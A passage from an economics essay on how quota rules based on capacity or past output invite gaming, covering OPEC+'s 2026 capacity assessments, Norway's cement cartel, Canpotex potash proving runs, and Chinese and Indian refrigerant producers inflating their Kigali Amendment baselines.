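The resulting capacities would serve as the reference for baselines in 2027, and members could have them reassessed every year. The round for 2028 was to begin in March 2027. In other quota schemes this is called updating, and here the measure is capacity. OPEC (2025) said only that the assessment would be a "reference" for the baselines, so ministers could still depart from the consultants' numbers.

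The assessments would also consider planned drilling and new projects. A member could therefore present an ambitious drilling programme, obtain a larger baseline and then scale the programme back. The next annual assessment might expose this, but only after the member had held the extra quota for a year.

### Iran's announced window

Iran's capacity for 2027 was to equal its average output in August, September and October 2026. OPEC's secondary sources, the outside organisations whose production estimates it uses, would supply the figures. Iran therefore knew eight months in advance which three months would count.

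On paper, this gave Iran an incentive to game the baseline. Pumping an extra 100,000 barrels a day for all 92 days would have required 9.2 million more barrels. If the higher average then counted for all of 2027, it would have added 36.5 million barrels to Iran's baseline for the year. The incentive was weaker in practice, because OPEC+ had long exempted Iran from its cuts. A larger baseline would have helped Iran only if the group applied quotas to Iran again.

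War then disrupted the plan. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a US blockade made it hard for Iran to sell its oil. Oil & Gas 360's *OPEC oil output lowest since at least 2000* (2026) reported that by June the blockade was already reducing Iranian production. The analyst Johnston (2026) reported in *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)* that Iran's output in October, the last month of the window, was at its lowest since the 1980s. A year earlier Iran had pumped 3.209 million barrels a day, according to OPEC figures in SHANA's *OPEC Report* (2025).

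Nobody can know whether Iran would have increased its output in peacetime to raise its baseline. But the episode shows another weakness of a short production window. If OPEC+ applied its rule as written, Iran would enter 2027 with a capacity figure that reflected the blockade more than its oilfields, and the United States, a rival producer, would in effect have lowered that figure.

The war also makes gaming by other members hard to spot. Saudi Arabia sharply increased its production to 10.882 million barrels a day in February 2026, during the assessment. Reuters' *OPEC+ oil output in October nears pre-Iran war rate* (2026) describes the increase as a move ahead of the strikes on Iran, and Saudi Arabia has often raised supply during disruptions, but the increase could also look like a demonstration of capacity.

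### The UAE leaves and Iraq objects

The UAE left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, as Xinhua's *Seven OPEC+ countries to raise oil output in July* (2026) reports. It didn't wait for the assessment, even though it had seemed likely to gain from it. The UAE said it wanted to prioritize expanding its production capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*, and the International Energy Agency expects its output to exceed 5 million barrels a day in 2027. Outside the alliance, the UAE could use all of its new capacity, not just the larger share that a higher baseline would have allowed.

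The remaining members said in June that they still wanted to complete the assessment. Malaysia asked that any new baselines be "fair, realistic and reflective of participating countries' production outlook", according to Xinhua's *Malaysia committed to 2026 energy production targets, global supply stability* (2026). The word "outlook" suggests that Malaysia wanted credit for future production as well as present capacity.

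Iraq had more at stake. In June it was pressing for a larger quota to recover revenue lost in the war, and its officials suggested it might leave OPEC, then withdrew the suggestion, according to World Oil's *Iraq seeks higher OPEC quota amid post-war production push* (2026). It then formally asked for a baseline of 6 million barrels a day, according to IranOilGas Network's *Iraq formally asks OPEC for 6 Mln bpd quota*. The consultants' preliminary estimate of its capacity was 4.9 million.

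| Iraq in autumn 2026 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| OPEC+ quota, September and October | 4.431 |
| Output in October, by OPEC's secondary sources | 4.49 |
| Consultants' preliminary estimate of capacity | 4.9 |
| Quota sought in late November | 5.9 |
| Baseline requested formally | 6.0 |

EconoTimes' *OPEC Crude Output Climbed to 27.16 Million Bpd in October* (2026) is the source for the October output, and Waters' *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* is the source for the quota sought in November. The estimate that Iraq rejected was already about 9% above what it was pumping, and Iraq wanted a figure a fifth higher than that estimate. At late November's Brent price of about $91 a barrel, another million barrels a day would bring in about $33 billion a year before costs. This is an upper limit, since a baseline is not a quota and extra supply would lower the price.

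*OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reported that Kazakhstan also considered its estimate too low. The two known objectors were the members that had most persistently missed their compensation targets. With higher baselines, the new limits could allow both to produce at levels that had broken the old ones.

OPEC+ postponed the decision at its meeting on 29 November 2026. Its statement cited market conditions and uncertainty, while delegates told Reuters that Iraq had challenged the findings and that the talks were difficult. Members that asked for more time have until the end of March 2027 to consult the assessors. Ministers plan to decide on 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allows, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). The argument over the first assessment may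 therefore continue into June 2027, when the second was due to begin.

Delegates said existing quotas would continue through the first quarter of 2027, but these hardly restrain the group as a whole. The consultancy Rystad Energy, cited by Waters, puts the combined quotas of the 17 countries subject to them at 34.45 million barrels a day and expects those countries to produce about 32.3 million. It estimates demand for their oil at only 28.5 million, which could force OPEC+ to make deeper cuts later. Members are contesting baselines now because baselines could determine how they share those cuts.

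In the days around the meeting, Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026) reported that Iraq was inclined to suspend its membership. EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026) reported on 1 December that Iraq's oil ministry had denied that it was considering a freeze or a withdrawal. The denial is the latest public development as of early December.

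### False claims and real capacity

The audit has made it harder for a country to obtain quota just by claiming more capacity. Iraq asked for a baseline of 6 million barrels a day but had to contend with an independent estimate more than a million lower. If the ceiling is fixed, other members have a reason to defend the lower estimate. The audit would also expose the cuts that PE Media Network describes, which exist only on paper, because a country's baseline could no longer be far above what it can pump.

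Measurement still leaves room for dispute. Saudi Arabia told OPEC that it produced 10.563 million barrels a day in October 2026, while the secondary sources put the figure at 9.19 million. This may be partly because they measure different things, as Johnston distinguishes the Saudi production figure from supply to the market. *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push* (Scott, 2026) reports a gap of 900,000 barrels a day between the Iraqi government's account of its output and independent measurements. If experts disagree this much about past output, they can easily disagree about how much countries could produce.

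Real capacity built to earn quota still passes the audit. Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented this as a strength of the mechanism, saying that it "rewards those who invest in their upstream", the industry's term for finding and producing oil. Suppose the ceiling is fixed, quotas average 85% of baselines, and OPEC+ allocates them in proportion to baselines. By the earlier formula, a member with 1% of the total baseline gains 0.84 barrels of quota for each barrel of capacity it adds. A member with 10% gains 0.77, and one with 30% gains 0.60.

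Under annual assessments, a country with 4 million barrels a day of capacity and a decline rate of 8% would have to add 320,000 barrels a day of capacity each year to keep its baseline. PE Media Network warns of a capacity race that could crash the price if members released the surplus oil. No clear evidence of such a race has emerged so far. The UAE expanded before the mechanism existed, and the war has disrupted production in the Gulf since the first assessment began.

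The UAE's exit suggests that rewarding members for building capacity may also give them more reason to leave, unless their quotas keep pace with what they build. The more a country can produce above its quota, the more extra oil it can sell by leaving the agreement.

An audit also cannot make a disappointed member accept its result. OPEC+ members approved the method before they knew their own figures, when each could still hope to gain. PE Media Network listed Iraq among the countries that expected the audit to support higher production. But ministers kept the final decision, so Iraq could reopen the question once it had seen its figure. Ministers might have avoided this by agreeing to adopt the consultants' figures automatically, with a limited right of appeal, although a member could still have left OPEC+.

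A larger member can gain more by threatening to leave. Angola, whose production was declining, objected to its target in 2023 but did not get the one it wanted. Iraq pumps about a sixth of OPEC's crude oil. If it left and produced freely, the other members would have to cut more to support the price, so they had good reason to give it more time.

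## Cement and potash sellers that shared sales by capacity

OPEC+ only began to measure capacity in 2026, so there is no long record yet of how its producers respond to a capacity baseline. Norway's cement makers ran a legal cartel that divided their home market by capacity from the 1920s until 1968. Once the government stopped controlling their investment, they built far more capacity than the country needed and exported the surplus cement, apparently at a loss. Canadian potash exporters use a similar rule today.

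### The Norwegian sales office

In the early 1920s, Norway's cement capacity was almost twice its demand. A price war broke out, and in 1923 the producers in the south set up a joint sales office to end it. By 1928 the northern producer had joined, an acquisition had reduced the number of firms to three, and the office sold all their cement.

*On the Workings of a Cartel* (Röller and Steen, 2005) reconstructs the arrangement. The cartel's office decided how much cement to sell at home and gave each firm a share of those sales in proportion to its capacity. Each firm chose how much capacity to build and exported whatever it made beyond its home quota. Cement is hard to store in bulk, and running a finished kiln at full rate was profitable, so capacity and output were practically the same.

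A tariff and high inbound freight costs kept imports into Norway small. The Norwegian firms exported mainly to the Americas and Africa, because selling in neighbouring countries could have provoked producers there to retaliate. The home price therefore stayed well above the export price.

### Why it paid to overbuild

In Röller and Steen's model of the cartel, each firm first chooses its capacity, knowing the sharing rule. The office then chooses home sales to maximise the firms' joint profit. The kilns are already built by then, so the office ignores their construction costs. It expands home sales until one more tonne sold at home, which slightly lowers the price of every other tonne sold there, adds only as much revenue as a tonne exported at the world price.

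In the first stage, firm i keeps adding capacity until

(1 − s_i) × (H/Q) × (P − R) = c − R

Here s_i is the firm's share of capacity, H is home sales, Q is total capacity, P is the home price, R is the export price and c is the full cost of one more tonne, including the cost of the plant. The left-hand side is the quota gained under a fixed cap, as in the sharing formula, multiplied by the extra revenue from selling at home. The right-hand side is the loss on exporting a tonne.

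LibreTexts' *Cartels and Deadweight Loss* gives a textbook example with three equal firms and invented numbers. A tonne costs $1,000 to make and sells for $150 abroad, while the cartel's sales office sells 3.15 million tonnes at home for $1,725 each. If capacity just covered home sales, a firm that added one tonne would gain two-thirds of a tonne of home quota from its rivals. The extra tonne would bring in about $1,200, more than the $1,000 it cost. All three firms therefore keep building until capacity reaches 3.89 million tonnes, and they export the surplus 0.74 million tonnes at a loss of $850 each.

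On these numbers, the firms together earn about $1.65 billion, while a monopoly would earn $2.65 billion. Without a cartel, if each firm chose its own output, they would earn about $1.98 billion. The capacity race can therefore cost producers more than they gain from the cartel, although the Norwegian firms did better than this.

### After the permits ended

Norway rationed equipment imports after the Second World War, and cement makers needed government permission to add capacity. That control ended by the mid-1950s, but the sales office and its sharing rule remained. From 1955 to 1968, production rose 150% while home consumption rose only 50%. In 1968 the firms exported 828,000 tonnes, almost as much as they had produced in all of 1955.

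This comparison is the best evidence that the rule caused the overbuilding, because the rule was the same before and after the permits ended. It isn't a clean experiment, since the end of rationing also made equipment easier to get for any purpose. The 1930s also fit this explanation less well. The cartel already existed, yet exports fell from over half of production to about a tenth by the start of the war. Perhaps the firms had started with so much surplus plant that they gained little by adding more.

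Röller and Steen consider two other explanations for the expansion. One is that the firms might have expected more demand than they got. But in 1957 Christiania Portland, the largest southern producer when the cartel was founded, made a detailed forecast that Norway would consume 1.35 million tonnes of cement in 1967, and it actually consumed 1.358 million. So the firms probably didn't expand because they overestimated home demand.

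The firms might also have built spare capacity to deter new competitors. Röller and Steen reply that producers elsewhere in Europe had the same motive but expanded their exports much later. This argument is weaker because the threat of entry could have differed between countries.

Larger kilns may also have contributed. An efficient kiln made about 150,000 tonnes a year after the war, but by 1966 and 1967 the largest kilns at two Norwegian plants each made 500,000. In a market of 1.35 million tonnes, a firm installing one of these could have had a surplus for years under any sharing rule. But Röller and Steen think the change was fairly smooth, because firms retired their old kilns gradually. Large kilns also don't explain why the firms didn't take turns building them, as a single owner probably would have.

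### What the race cost

To find out whether the exports lost money, Röller and Steen needed the firms' marginal cost, which companies rarely publish. They inferred it from the capacity condition above, treating the three firms as equal in size:

c = R + (1 − 1/3) × (H/Q) × (P − R)

Prices, home sales and production were on record, so they could calculate c for each year without first estimating demand. They then checked that c always exceeded the export price, but this test is weak because the formula guarantees that result whenever the home price is higher than the export price.

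The comparison with accounting data is more useful. The estimates have a correlation of 0.96 with the firms' unit costs for wages, energy and materials, and the correlation for year-to-year changes is 0.59. This supports the trend in the estimates more than their level, so the size of the export loss still depends on the model. The estimated cost also includes building the plant. A firm could cover the running costs of an existing kiln by exporting and still lose money on building it.

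Röller and Steen then estimated what would have happened if a monopoly or three competing firms had replaced the cartel. The amounts are in millions of kroner at 1985 prices.

| Replacement for the cartel | Change for firms, 1955–1968 | Change for buyers, 1955–1968 | Net change, 1955–1968 | Net change, 1968 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | +189 | −285 | −96 | +11 |
| Competition | −669 | +1,468 | +799 | +131 |

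The firms earned 189 million kroner less than a monopoly would have, mainly because of their exports, but 669 million more than they would have by competing. Overbuilding and the lower home price therefore cost them about 22% of the extra profit that a monopoly could have earned over competing firms. In 1968 the share was about 31%. Norwegian buyers paid less than a monopoly would have charged, but far more than they would have paid under competition.

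In 1968, when a seven-year agreement between them was about to expire, the firms merged into one company, Norcem. The merger ended their incentive to take quota from each other, and Norcem closed the excess capacity during the 1970s. According to the textbook, production did not fall back to the level of consumption until the early 1980s.

Cartels in other countries had such races too. Röller and Steen quote the economist F. M. Scherer, who wrote that German cartels of the 1920s and 1930s allocated shares by production capacity, and that members "raced to increase their sales quotas by building more capacity". German cement makers had one of these cartels. Röller and Steen also cite work on Japanese cartels of the 1950s and 1960s, where the same kind of rule led to excess capacity in many industries.

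### Proving runs at Canpotex

Canpotex sells Canadian potash, a group of potassium salts used mainly as fertiliser, outside Canada and the United States. In 2014, its members were PotashCorp, Mosaic and Agrium. PotashCorp and Agrium later merged to form Nutrien, which now owns Canpotex jointly with Mosaic (Argus, *Canpotex potash sales fully committed through Q3*, 2025).

Under Canpotex's *Consolidated, Restated and Amended Producer Agreement* (2014), a member's entitlement is its share of the members' total capacity multiplied by forecast export sales. Members choose their own output, as the Norwegian firms did, but they generally have to export through Canpotex. A member with surplus capacity therefore can't sell the extra potash abroad on its own. It can sell more in North America or leave the capacity idle.

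To get credit for a major expansion, a member had to run the enlarged mine for 90 operating days on dates it chose. Auditors then scaled the result up to a year of 350 operating days. Mosaic did this at its Colonsay mine in late 2014. According to Argus' *Mosaic sets potash production record in Q4* (2015), the company produced a record 2.6 million tonnes that quarter and ran at 91% of its operational capacity, up from 65% a year earlier. Colonsay's recorded capacity rose from 1.8 to 2.5 million tonnes a year.

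Mosaic sold 2.3 million tonnes in the same quarter and used the rest of its output to rebuild depleted stocks, so the run itself probably wasted little. From January 2015 Mosaic had 40.6% of Canpotex's sales. After a proving run at its Vanscoy mine, Agrium (2015) expected its own share to rise to about 10.5% from the start of 2016, up from about 8% under the capacities in the 2014 agreement.

A mine keeps its proven capacity when it later slows down. Mosaic (2026) gives these figures for its Canadian mines in 2025, in millions of tonnes:

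| Mine | Proven capacity, used for quota | Operational capacity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esterhazy | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Belle Plaine | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Colonsay | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Total | 12.8 | 10.8 | 8.5 |

Proven capacity is a peak figure that makes no allowance for maintenance, unlike OPEC+'s maximum sustainable capacity. Mosaic's Colonsay mine produced less than a third of the amount that counted towards the company's quota. Mosaic raises or lowers the mine's output with demand, so the mine has some value apart from its quota.

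PotashCorp had similar gaps between capacity and output. Mining Weekly's *PotashCorp curtails output as market slumps* (2016) put the Allan mine's capacity at 4 million tonnes and its forecast output at 2.6 million, and Lanigan's at 3.8 million and 2 million. In late 2017 the company planned to stop both mines for two months or more and rely on Rocanville, its lowest-cost mine, according to Mining Weekly's *PotashCorp curtails some capacity; Mosaic flags Irma disruption*.

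Since 2014 Mosaic has increased the capacity that counts towards its quota from 10.1 to 12.8 million tonnes, but its normal entitlement has fallen from 42.5% to 36.2% because the other Canpotex members expanded faster. These figures imply that the members' total counted capacity rose by almost half, from 23.8 to about 35 million tonnes. The companies may have wanted the capacity anyway, for North American sales or because they expected demand to grow. Canpotex has no equivalent of Norway's permits that would help to distinguish these motives from the pursuit of quota.

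### How Canpotex polices capacity claims

The 2014 agreement contains detailed rules against inflated results. An expansion could raise a member's entitlement only if it cost at least $150 million and added at least 200,000 tonnes. Auditors compared the new result with the mine's recorded capacity or its best 90 days in the previous year, whichever was higher, so a member couldn't present old capacity as new.

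Some mines dissolve potash underground and let it crystallise in ponds. Such a mine could improve its result by using up potash that had accumulated before the run, so auditors measured the potash in the ponds before and after, and deducted 85% of any decline.

Members that don't use their full quota also lose part of it temporarily. Suppose a member has the right to supply 3 million tonnes but commits only 2.4 million. If total sales stay the same, its limit is 2.6 million the next year and 2.8 million the year after. This rule makes capacity that exists only on paper less valuable, but a member can still keep an expensive mine in reserve and fill its quota from a cheaper one.

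In January 2017 Canpotex replaced the 90-day run with an audit by independent engineers and a validation run of 10 to 14 days (Canpotex 2017). Members no longer had to produce for three months just to prove their capacity. However, a member dissatisfied with the engineers' figure may still do a 90-day run and use that result instead. This favours higher figures, since a member will normally ask for the second test only if it expects to do better.

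A favourable audit doesn't always lead to more quota. After Mosaic expanded Esterhazy, an outside audit put the mine's capacity at 7.8 million tonnes, but Mosaic reports that it has been unable to use the audit to raise its entitlement. The extra 1.5 million tonnes would lift Mosaic's share to about 39% if nothing else changed. Under the 2014 agreement, any increase needed written acceptance from the other producers, who could not refuse unreasonably. Mosaic does not say whether their acceptance is the obstacle, but they would lose share by giving it.

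### Capacity as a bargaining threat

Producers may overbuild even when no formula links quotas to capacity. *Cartels, Profits and Excess Capacity* (Osborne and Pitchik, 1987) models two firms that choose their capacities and then bargain over quotas. If the talks fail, they compete on price. If they agree, each firm gets what it would have earned under price competition plus half of the extra profit from agreeing. Spare capacity lets a firm hurt its rival more in a price war, so the rival will concede more to avoid one.

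The two firms build more than they will use if a unit of capacity costs less than half the monopoly margin (the monopoly price minus the running cost). Suppose that margin is $40 and the firms' combined capacity just covers the monopoly output. One more unit of capacity would raise a firm's earnings in a price war by about $40 relative to its rival's. The firm keeps half of that advantage in the settlement, so the extra unit is worth about $20 even if it never runs.

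With a capacity cost of $16 per unit, a straight-line demand curve and a monopoly output of 100 units, each firm would build capacity for 60 units and sell 50. Neither firm gains an advantage, because both have made the same threat, but together they have paid for 20 idle units, which reduces their joint profit from $2,400 to $2,080.

In this model, when the firms have more capacity than they need, the smaller one earns more profit per unit of capacity, because it too can wreck the agreement by cutting its price. If each firm had enough capacity to supply the whole market even at a price that only covered running costs, they would split the profit equally, regardless of their sizes.

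Osborne and Pitchik assume that no third firm can enter and that the two firms choose their capacities once, before they negotiate. OPEC had more members, and they bargained repeatedly. Still, the theory helps explain why Saudi Arabia could use its spare capacity to win a promise of quota after flooding the market in 1986, even though OPEC had no formula tying quotas to capacity. So dropping such a formula would not end the incentive to overbuild if producers could still threaten one another with their capacity.

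## Refrigerant makers in China and India during the baseline years

Unlike the cement and potash producers, who wrote their own sharing rules, refrigerant makers in China and India got theirs from the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 treaty that set the baseline years long before they began. Chinese producers responded by selling refrigerant below cost during 2020–2022 to raise their baselines. Indian producers, whose baseline period ends in December 2026, have also been trying to raise theirs, but while selling at a profit.

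### A treaty with its baseline years still ahead

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are the gases in most modern air conditioners. They replaced chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase HFCs down. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) projects that the agreement will prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.

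The amendment limits each country's HFC production and consumption to a percentage of a baseline. Developed countries' baselines used figures from 2011–2013, years that were already over when it was adopted. According to the EPA's *HFC Allowances*, the United States later based each company's allowance on its three highest years between 2011 and 2019. That period ended before Congress ordered the phasedown in 2020. Developing countries, where HFC use was growing quickly, got later baseline years.

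| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| HFC record that counts | Average of 2020–2022 | Average of 2024–2026 |
| Freeze at the baseline | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Last cut | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Both baselines also include an allowance equal to 65% of an earlier baseline for HCFCs, the older refrigerants that HFCs were replacing. That earlier baseline was already fixed, so producing more HFCs could raise only the rest of the new baseline. Chinese firms had more than three years' notice of when their production would start to count toward it.

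### From a national cap to company quotas

In China, national output determined the size of the cap and company output determined how the government divided it. The Chinese environment ministry's draft *2024 HFC Quota Plan* set the national production baseline at the equivalent of 1.852 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It then gave each company, for almost every gas, a quota equal to that company's own average output:

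quota = (output in 2020 + output in 2021 + output in 2022) / 3

Each company's quota equaled its own baseline, so the largest Chinese producers had as much reason to add a tonne of production as the smallest did.

Companies didn't know the exact formula while they were racing, because the ministry didn't settle it until 2023. But they would have had at least as much to gain if the ministry had divided the whole national cap in proportion to output. Each tonne added to the average would have raised the national cap by a tonne, and the HCFC allowance would have made the cap larger than the output it was based on.

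The quota rule counted exports the same as domestic sales, so a firm could build its sales record by selling abroad at a loss. A firm could also transfer quota to another producer, so quota was valuable even to a firm with an inefficient plant. A plant that opened after 31 December 2022 got no quota of its own and had to obtain it from existing holders.

### Three years of cheap refrigerant

Juhua, China's largest HFC producer, sold 45.67% more HFC refrigerant in 2020 than in 2019, at prices 31.91% lower, according to the financial newspaper Securities Times. These figures imply that its revenue from the gases fell by about 1%.

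Around the end of 2022, producers were quoting 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne for R32, the main refrigerant in new Chinese home air conditioners. It generally cost about 18,000 yuan a tonne to make, so they lost 4,000 to 6,000 yuan on each tonne. Some prices had recovered from earlier lows but were still near the bottom of the cycle.

Producers also built far more capacity than they used. The figures below are in thousands of tonnes a year.

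| Gas | Capacity, September 2022 | Output, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| R32 | 502 | 244 |
| R125 | 342 | 157 |
| R134a | 335 | 151 |

Capacity was about twice output. The surplus may have been smaller than that implies, because some plants can switch between R32 and R134a and the totals might count them twice. Unlike at Canpotex, idle capacity did not count toward a company's quota, but it let the company raise output quickly during the reference period.

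The companies were open about their motive. A Juhua manager told Securities Times that the company had sacrificed profit in the three-year fight for quotas and would end up with the most quota however the government set the rules. A representative of Sanmei, another large producer, said that sales in 2023 would no longer affect quotas and asked why anyone would then sell at a loss. Yonghe, a smaller producer, had already stopped making R32 and expected its recent sales to earn it about enough quota.

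The environment ministry reached the same conclusion after surveying the industry. In its explanatory note on the draft plan, the ministry wrote that producers had kept HFCs in fairly ample supply during the baseline years to raise their production quotas. It described prices as "relatively stable", much milder wording than the newspaper's, but also warned of further oversupply.

Securities Times blames the price war for the fall in these companies' profits between 2019 and 2020. The pandemic probably contributed, since a Juhua manager said it had held down normal demand for three years, which would have lowered prices even without a race. Weak demand cannot explain why companies kept expanding at a loss, though a fight for customers might. The companies also said they planned to stop once the window closed, which points more directly to quotas. According to the Ozone Secretariat, HFC production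 in developing countries under the treaty also began to fall in 2023, and China accounts for most of that production.

### The freeze and the inspections

On 28 December 2021 the ministry announced a freeze on new capacity for five HFCs, starting four days later. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reports that these five, of the eleven HFCs China produced, made up more than 75% of the country's HFC production. Projects that already had environmental approval could still go ahead.

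The freeze on new plants came too late to prevent the race. Two of the three baseline years were over, and companies could increase their output in the third by running plants they already had. Roughly half of the industry's capacity was idle, so the losses on each sale probably restrained output in 2022 more than the freeze did. The freeze may still have prevented a last wave of construction.

Before issuing quotas, the ministry sent outside inspectors and industry experts to check the 2020–2022 figures of every HFC producer in the country. It also refused quotas to companies that had dismantled their HFC plants or used them to make ozone-depleting chemicals illegally. These checks could expose invented production, but producers mainly gamed the baseline by making real HFCs and selling them at a loss.

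The ministry also limited the effect of the race by initially holding back most of the HCFC allowance, so company quotas roughly matched past output and totalled less than the full national cap. The final plan, which ChemRadar's *China Establishes HFCs Quota* (2023) dates to 6 November 2023, kept the national production limit at about 1.85 billion tonnes.

### What the quotas were worth

Refrigerant prices rose steeply after quotas took effect in 2024. By 27 March 2026, R32 sold for 63,500 yuan a tonne in China, according to a weekly report on the fluorochemical industry (Jin, Bi and Li, 2026). That is about five times the price at the end of the baseline years.

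The companies' profits recovered too. The table gives net profits in millions of yuan, and its last column covers only a quarter or half a year.

| Company | 2019 | 2020 | Under quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juhua | 899 | 95 | 1,197 (third quarter of 2025) |
| Sanmei | 646 | 222 | 1,070 (first half of 2026) |
| Yonghe | 139 | 102 | 513 (first half of 2026) |

The recent figures for Juhua come from Chen and Ma (2025), and those for the other two companies come from Sanmei's *2026 Half-Year Report* and Yonghe's *Preliminary Results for the First Half of 2026*. All three companies also make other chemicals, so refrigerants don't account for the whole change. At Sanmei, though, it is fairly clear that higher refrigerant prices were the cause. The company produced 9% less refrigerant in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and sold 2% less, but its average price rose by 22% to 47,651 yuan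 a tonne.

Sanmei's quotas for 2026 also show which kind of record the formula rewarded.

| Gas | Sanmei's capacity (tonnes) | Quota for 2026 (tonnes) | Share of national quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| R134a | 65,000 | 49,900 | 23.6% |
| R125 | 52,000 | 30,800 | 18.3% |
| R32 | 40,000 | 33,100 | 11.7% |
| R143a | 10,000 | 6,300 | 13.9% |

At the end of 2021, Sanmei had 16.75% of China's capacity for R134a and 14.09% for R125. Its quota shares are much larger, presumably because it had used more of its capacity than its rivals had, although later transfers could also have changed the shares. Even so, 28% of its capacity for these four gases exceeds its quotas.

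Juhua kept its lead, as its manager had predicted. In 2025 it and its subsidiaries held quotas for 297,800 tonnes of HFCs, about 39% of the national total for the gases they make. Some of that came from its takeover of another producer, Zibo Feiyuan, rather than from Juhua's own race for quota.

Quotas have changed little overall since the race. CHEAA, a Chinese appliance industry association, puts the total for 2026 at 797,845 tonnes, up less than 1% from 2025. The increase included 1,171 tonnes of R32, which CHEAA says was meant to ease shortages and reduce costs for appliance makers.

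### The return on one loss-making tonne

At a loss of about 5,000 yuan a tonne, a company that made one extra tonne in each of the three baseline years lost about 15,000 yuan in all. In return, it could make one more tonne every year from 2024. A rough estimate of its profit on that tonne assumes that production still cost 18,000 yuan and uses the average refrigerant prices that Juhua and Sanmei reported. Juhua's 2024 price is calculated from its 2025 price and the reported growth rate.

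| Year | Average price (yuan per tonne) | Margin over a cost of 18,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (Juhua, third quarter) | 28,200 | 10,200 |
| 2025 (Sanmei, first half) | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| 2026 (Sanmei, first half) | 47,700 | 29,700 |

If these prices held all year, the extra quota earned about 61,000 yuan in its first three years, four times what it had cost. Discounted to 2020 at 10% a year, the losses were about 13,700 yuan and the earnings about 36,800, or 2.7 times as much. The company would have recovered its losses before the end of 2025, and the quota stays at its full level until at least 2028.

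These are estimates for a typical tonne, and none of the companies has published such a calculation. The average prices include several gases with different costs. The cost of R32 has not stayed at 18,000 yuan either, and Sanmei paid more than twice as much for sulphuric acid in early 2026 as it had a year earlier. But R32 sold for well above the averages in the table. If the 18,000 yuan included fixed costs such as depreciation, an extra tonne from a half-idle plant lost less than 5,000 yuan.

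The companies could not have known in 2020 how far prices would rise, but a much smaller rise would have been enough to recover their losses. A margin of about 4,800 yuan a year from 2024 to 2028 would have covered the discounted losses. A company that thought it had only an even chance of getting the quota would have needed about 9,600 yuan a year, slightly less than the estimated margin in 2024.

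The race was less clearly good for the industry as a whole. Extra output lowered the price of every tonne sold during the baseline years, and the larger quotas made refrigerants less scarce afterwards. If all the producers had held back, they would have avoided most of the losses and had a tighter cap. The size of the reward also depended on the ministry withholding most of the HCFC allowance, since issuing it all in 2024 would have kept prices lower.

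### India's window

India's national baseline will include HFC output up to the end of 2026. SRF is one of the country's main producers. In its *Q3 & 9M FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held in January, SRF's chairman, Ashish Bharat Ram, said that higher demand in the coming season should help the company "maximize our production quota under the Kigali framework". He said SRF could not add more capacity, so it had to produce as much as possible in 2026 with its existing capacity.

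An analyst on the call put SRF's R32 capacity at 27,000 to 28,000 tonnes. Bharat Ram declined to comment on the figure because he considered it an important part of the company's strategy "to create a baseline". If SRF expects to compete for quota shares, the secrecy is understandable, because a rival that knew how much SRF could make would have a better idea of how much it needed to make itself.

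Others are still adding capacity. Tanfac Industries planned to open a plant in the last quarter of 2026 that could make 20,000 tonnes of R32 a year, more than the 17,000 to 18,000 tonnes that SRF estimated India used annually. If the plant ran at full rate from 1 October, it would make 5,000 tonnes before the baseline window closed. Averaged over three years, that output would give it a baseline of about 1,700 tonnes, or 8% of its capacity.

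Gujarat Fluorochemicals announced a further expansion in mid-2026. According to Chemical Weekly's *GFL to expand refrigerant capacity; sets up semiconductor-focused chemicals arm* (2026), it will add R134a to its range and wants to make full use of its entitlement under the Kigali Amendment. That wording suggests the company may want the new plant to use quota as well as to earn it. R134a capacity that opens in the second half of 2026 can add little to a three-year average, but it might let the company choose a more profitable mix of gases later.

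Building a new plant makes more sense if company quotas will not depend only on recent output. Bharat Ram was confident that quotas would follow production in 2024–2026 and that a plant opened in 2027 would get none. The government has been less definite. On 1 April 2026, the Indian Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Restriction for production of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) while granting environmental clearance* (2026) barred new HFC capacity for refrigerants and other uses that the treaty controls, but only after 31 December 2027, so plants can still open in 2027, the year after the baseline closes.

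The same order provides for a framework for permitting production that will take into account the capacity operating on 1 January 2028. It does not specify how much weight capacity will have, but a company could reasonably see it as a reason to finish a plant by then. The national cap will already be fixed, so any quota for such a plant would have to come from existing producers or from the HCFC allowance. SRF has good reason to argue that only the 2024–2026 record should count, while newcomers such as Tanfac would gain from a rule based on capacity.

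China had closed both routes by the time its baseline years ended. India has instead announced, 21 months in advance, the date on which it will count capacity, but not how it will use the count. It might still give late plants nothing, in which case their owners will have paid for capacity they can use freely for only a year.

### Quota-seeking and the demand for cooling

Gaming is harder to identify in India because expansion there is profitable regardless of quotas. More Indians are buying air conditioners, and SRF expects to shift its exports to the home market as demand grows. Gujarat Fluorochemicals also cited rising demand in India and abroad. Unlike the Chinese firms, neither company has had to sell below cost to build its baseline record.

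China's quotas ended the race among its own producers and made it cheaper for Indian producers to raise their baselines. The Indian producer SRF attributed its record refrigerant results in late 2025 partly to high world prices, which it traced to restricted Chinese supply. HSBC estimated that China's exports of R32 fell by 17,000 tonnes in January–July 2026 and expected Indian producers to benefit, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's report on SRF's shares (2026). The cost of a larger baseline in the payoff condition is therefore probably below zero for Indian producers, because they profit from the extra output that raises it.

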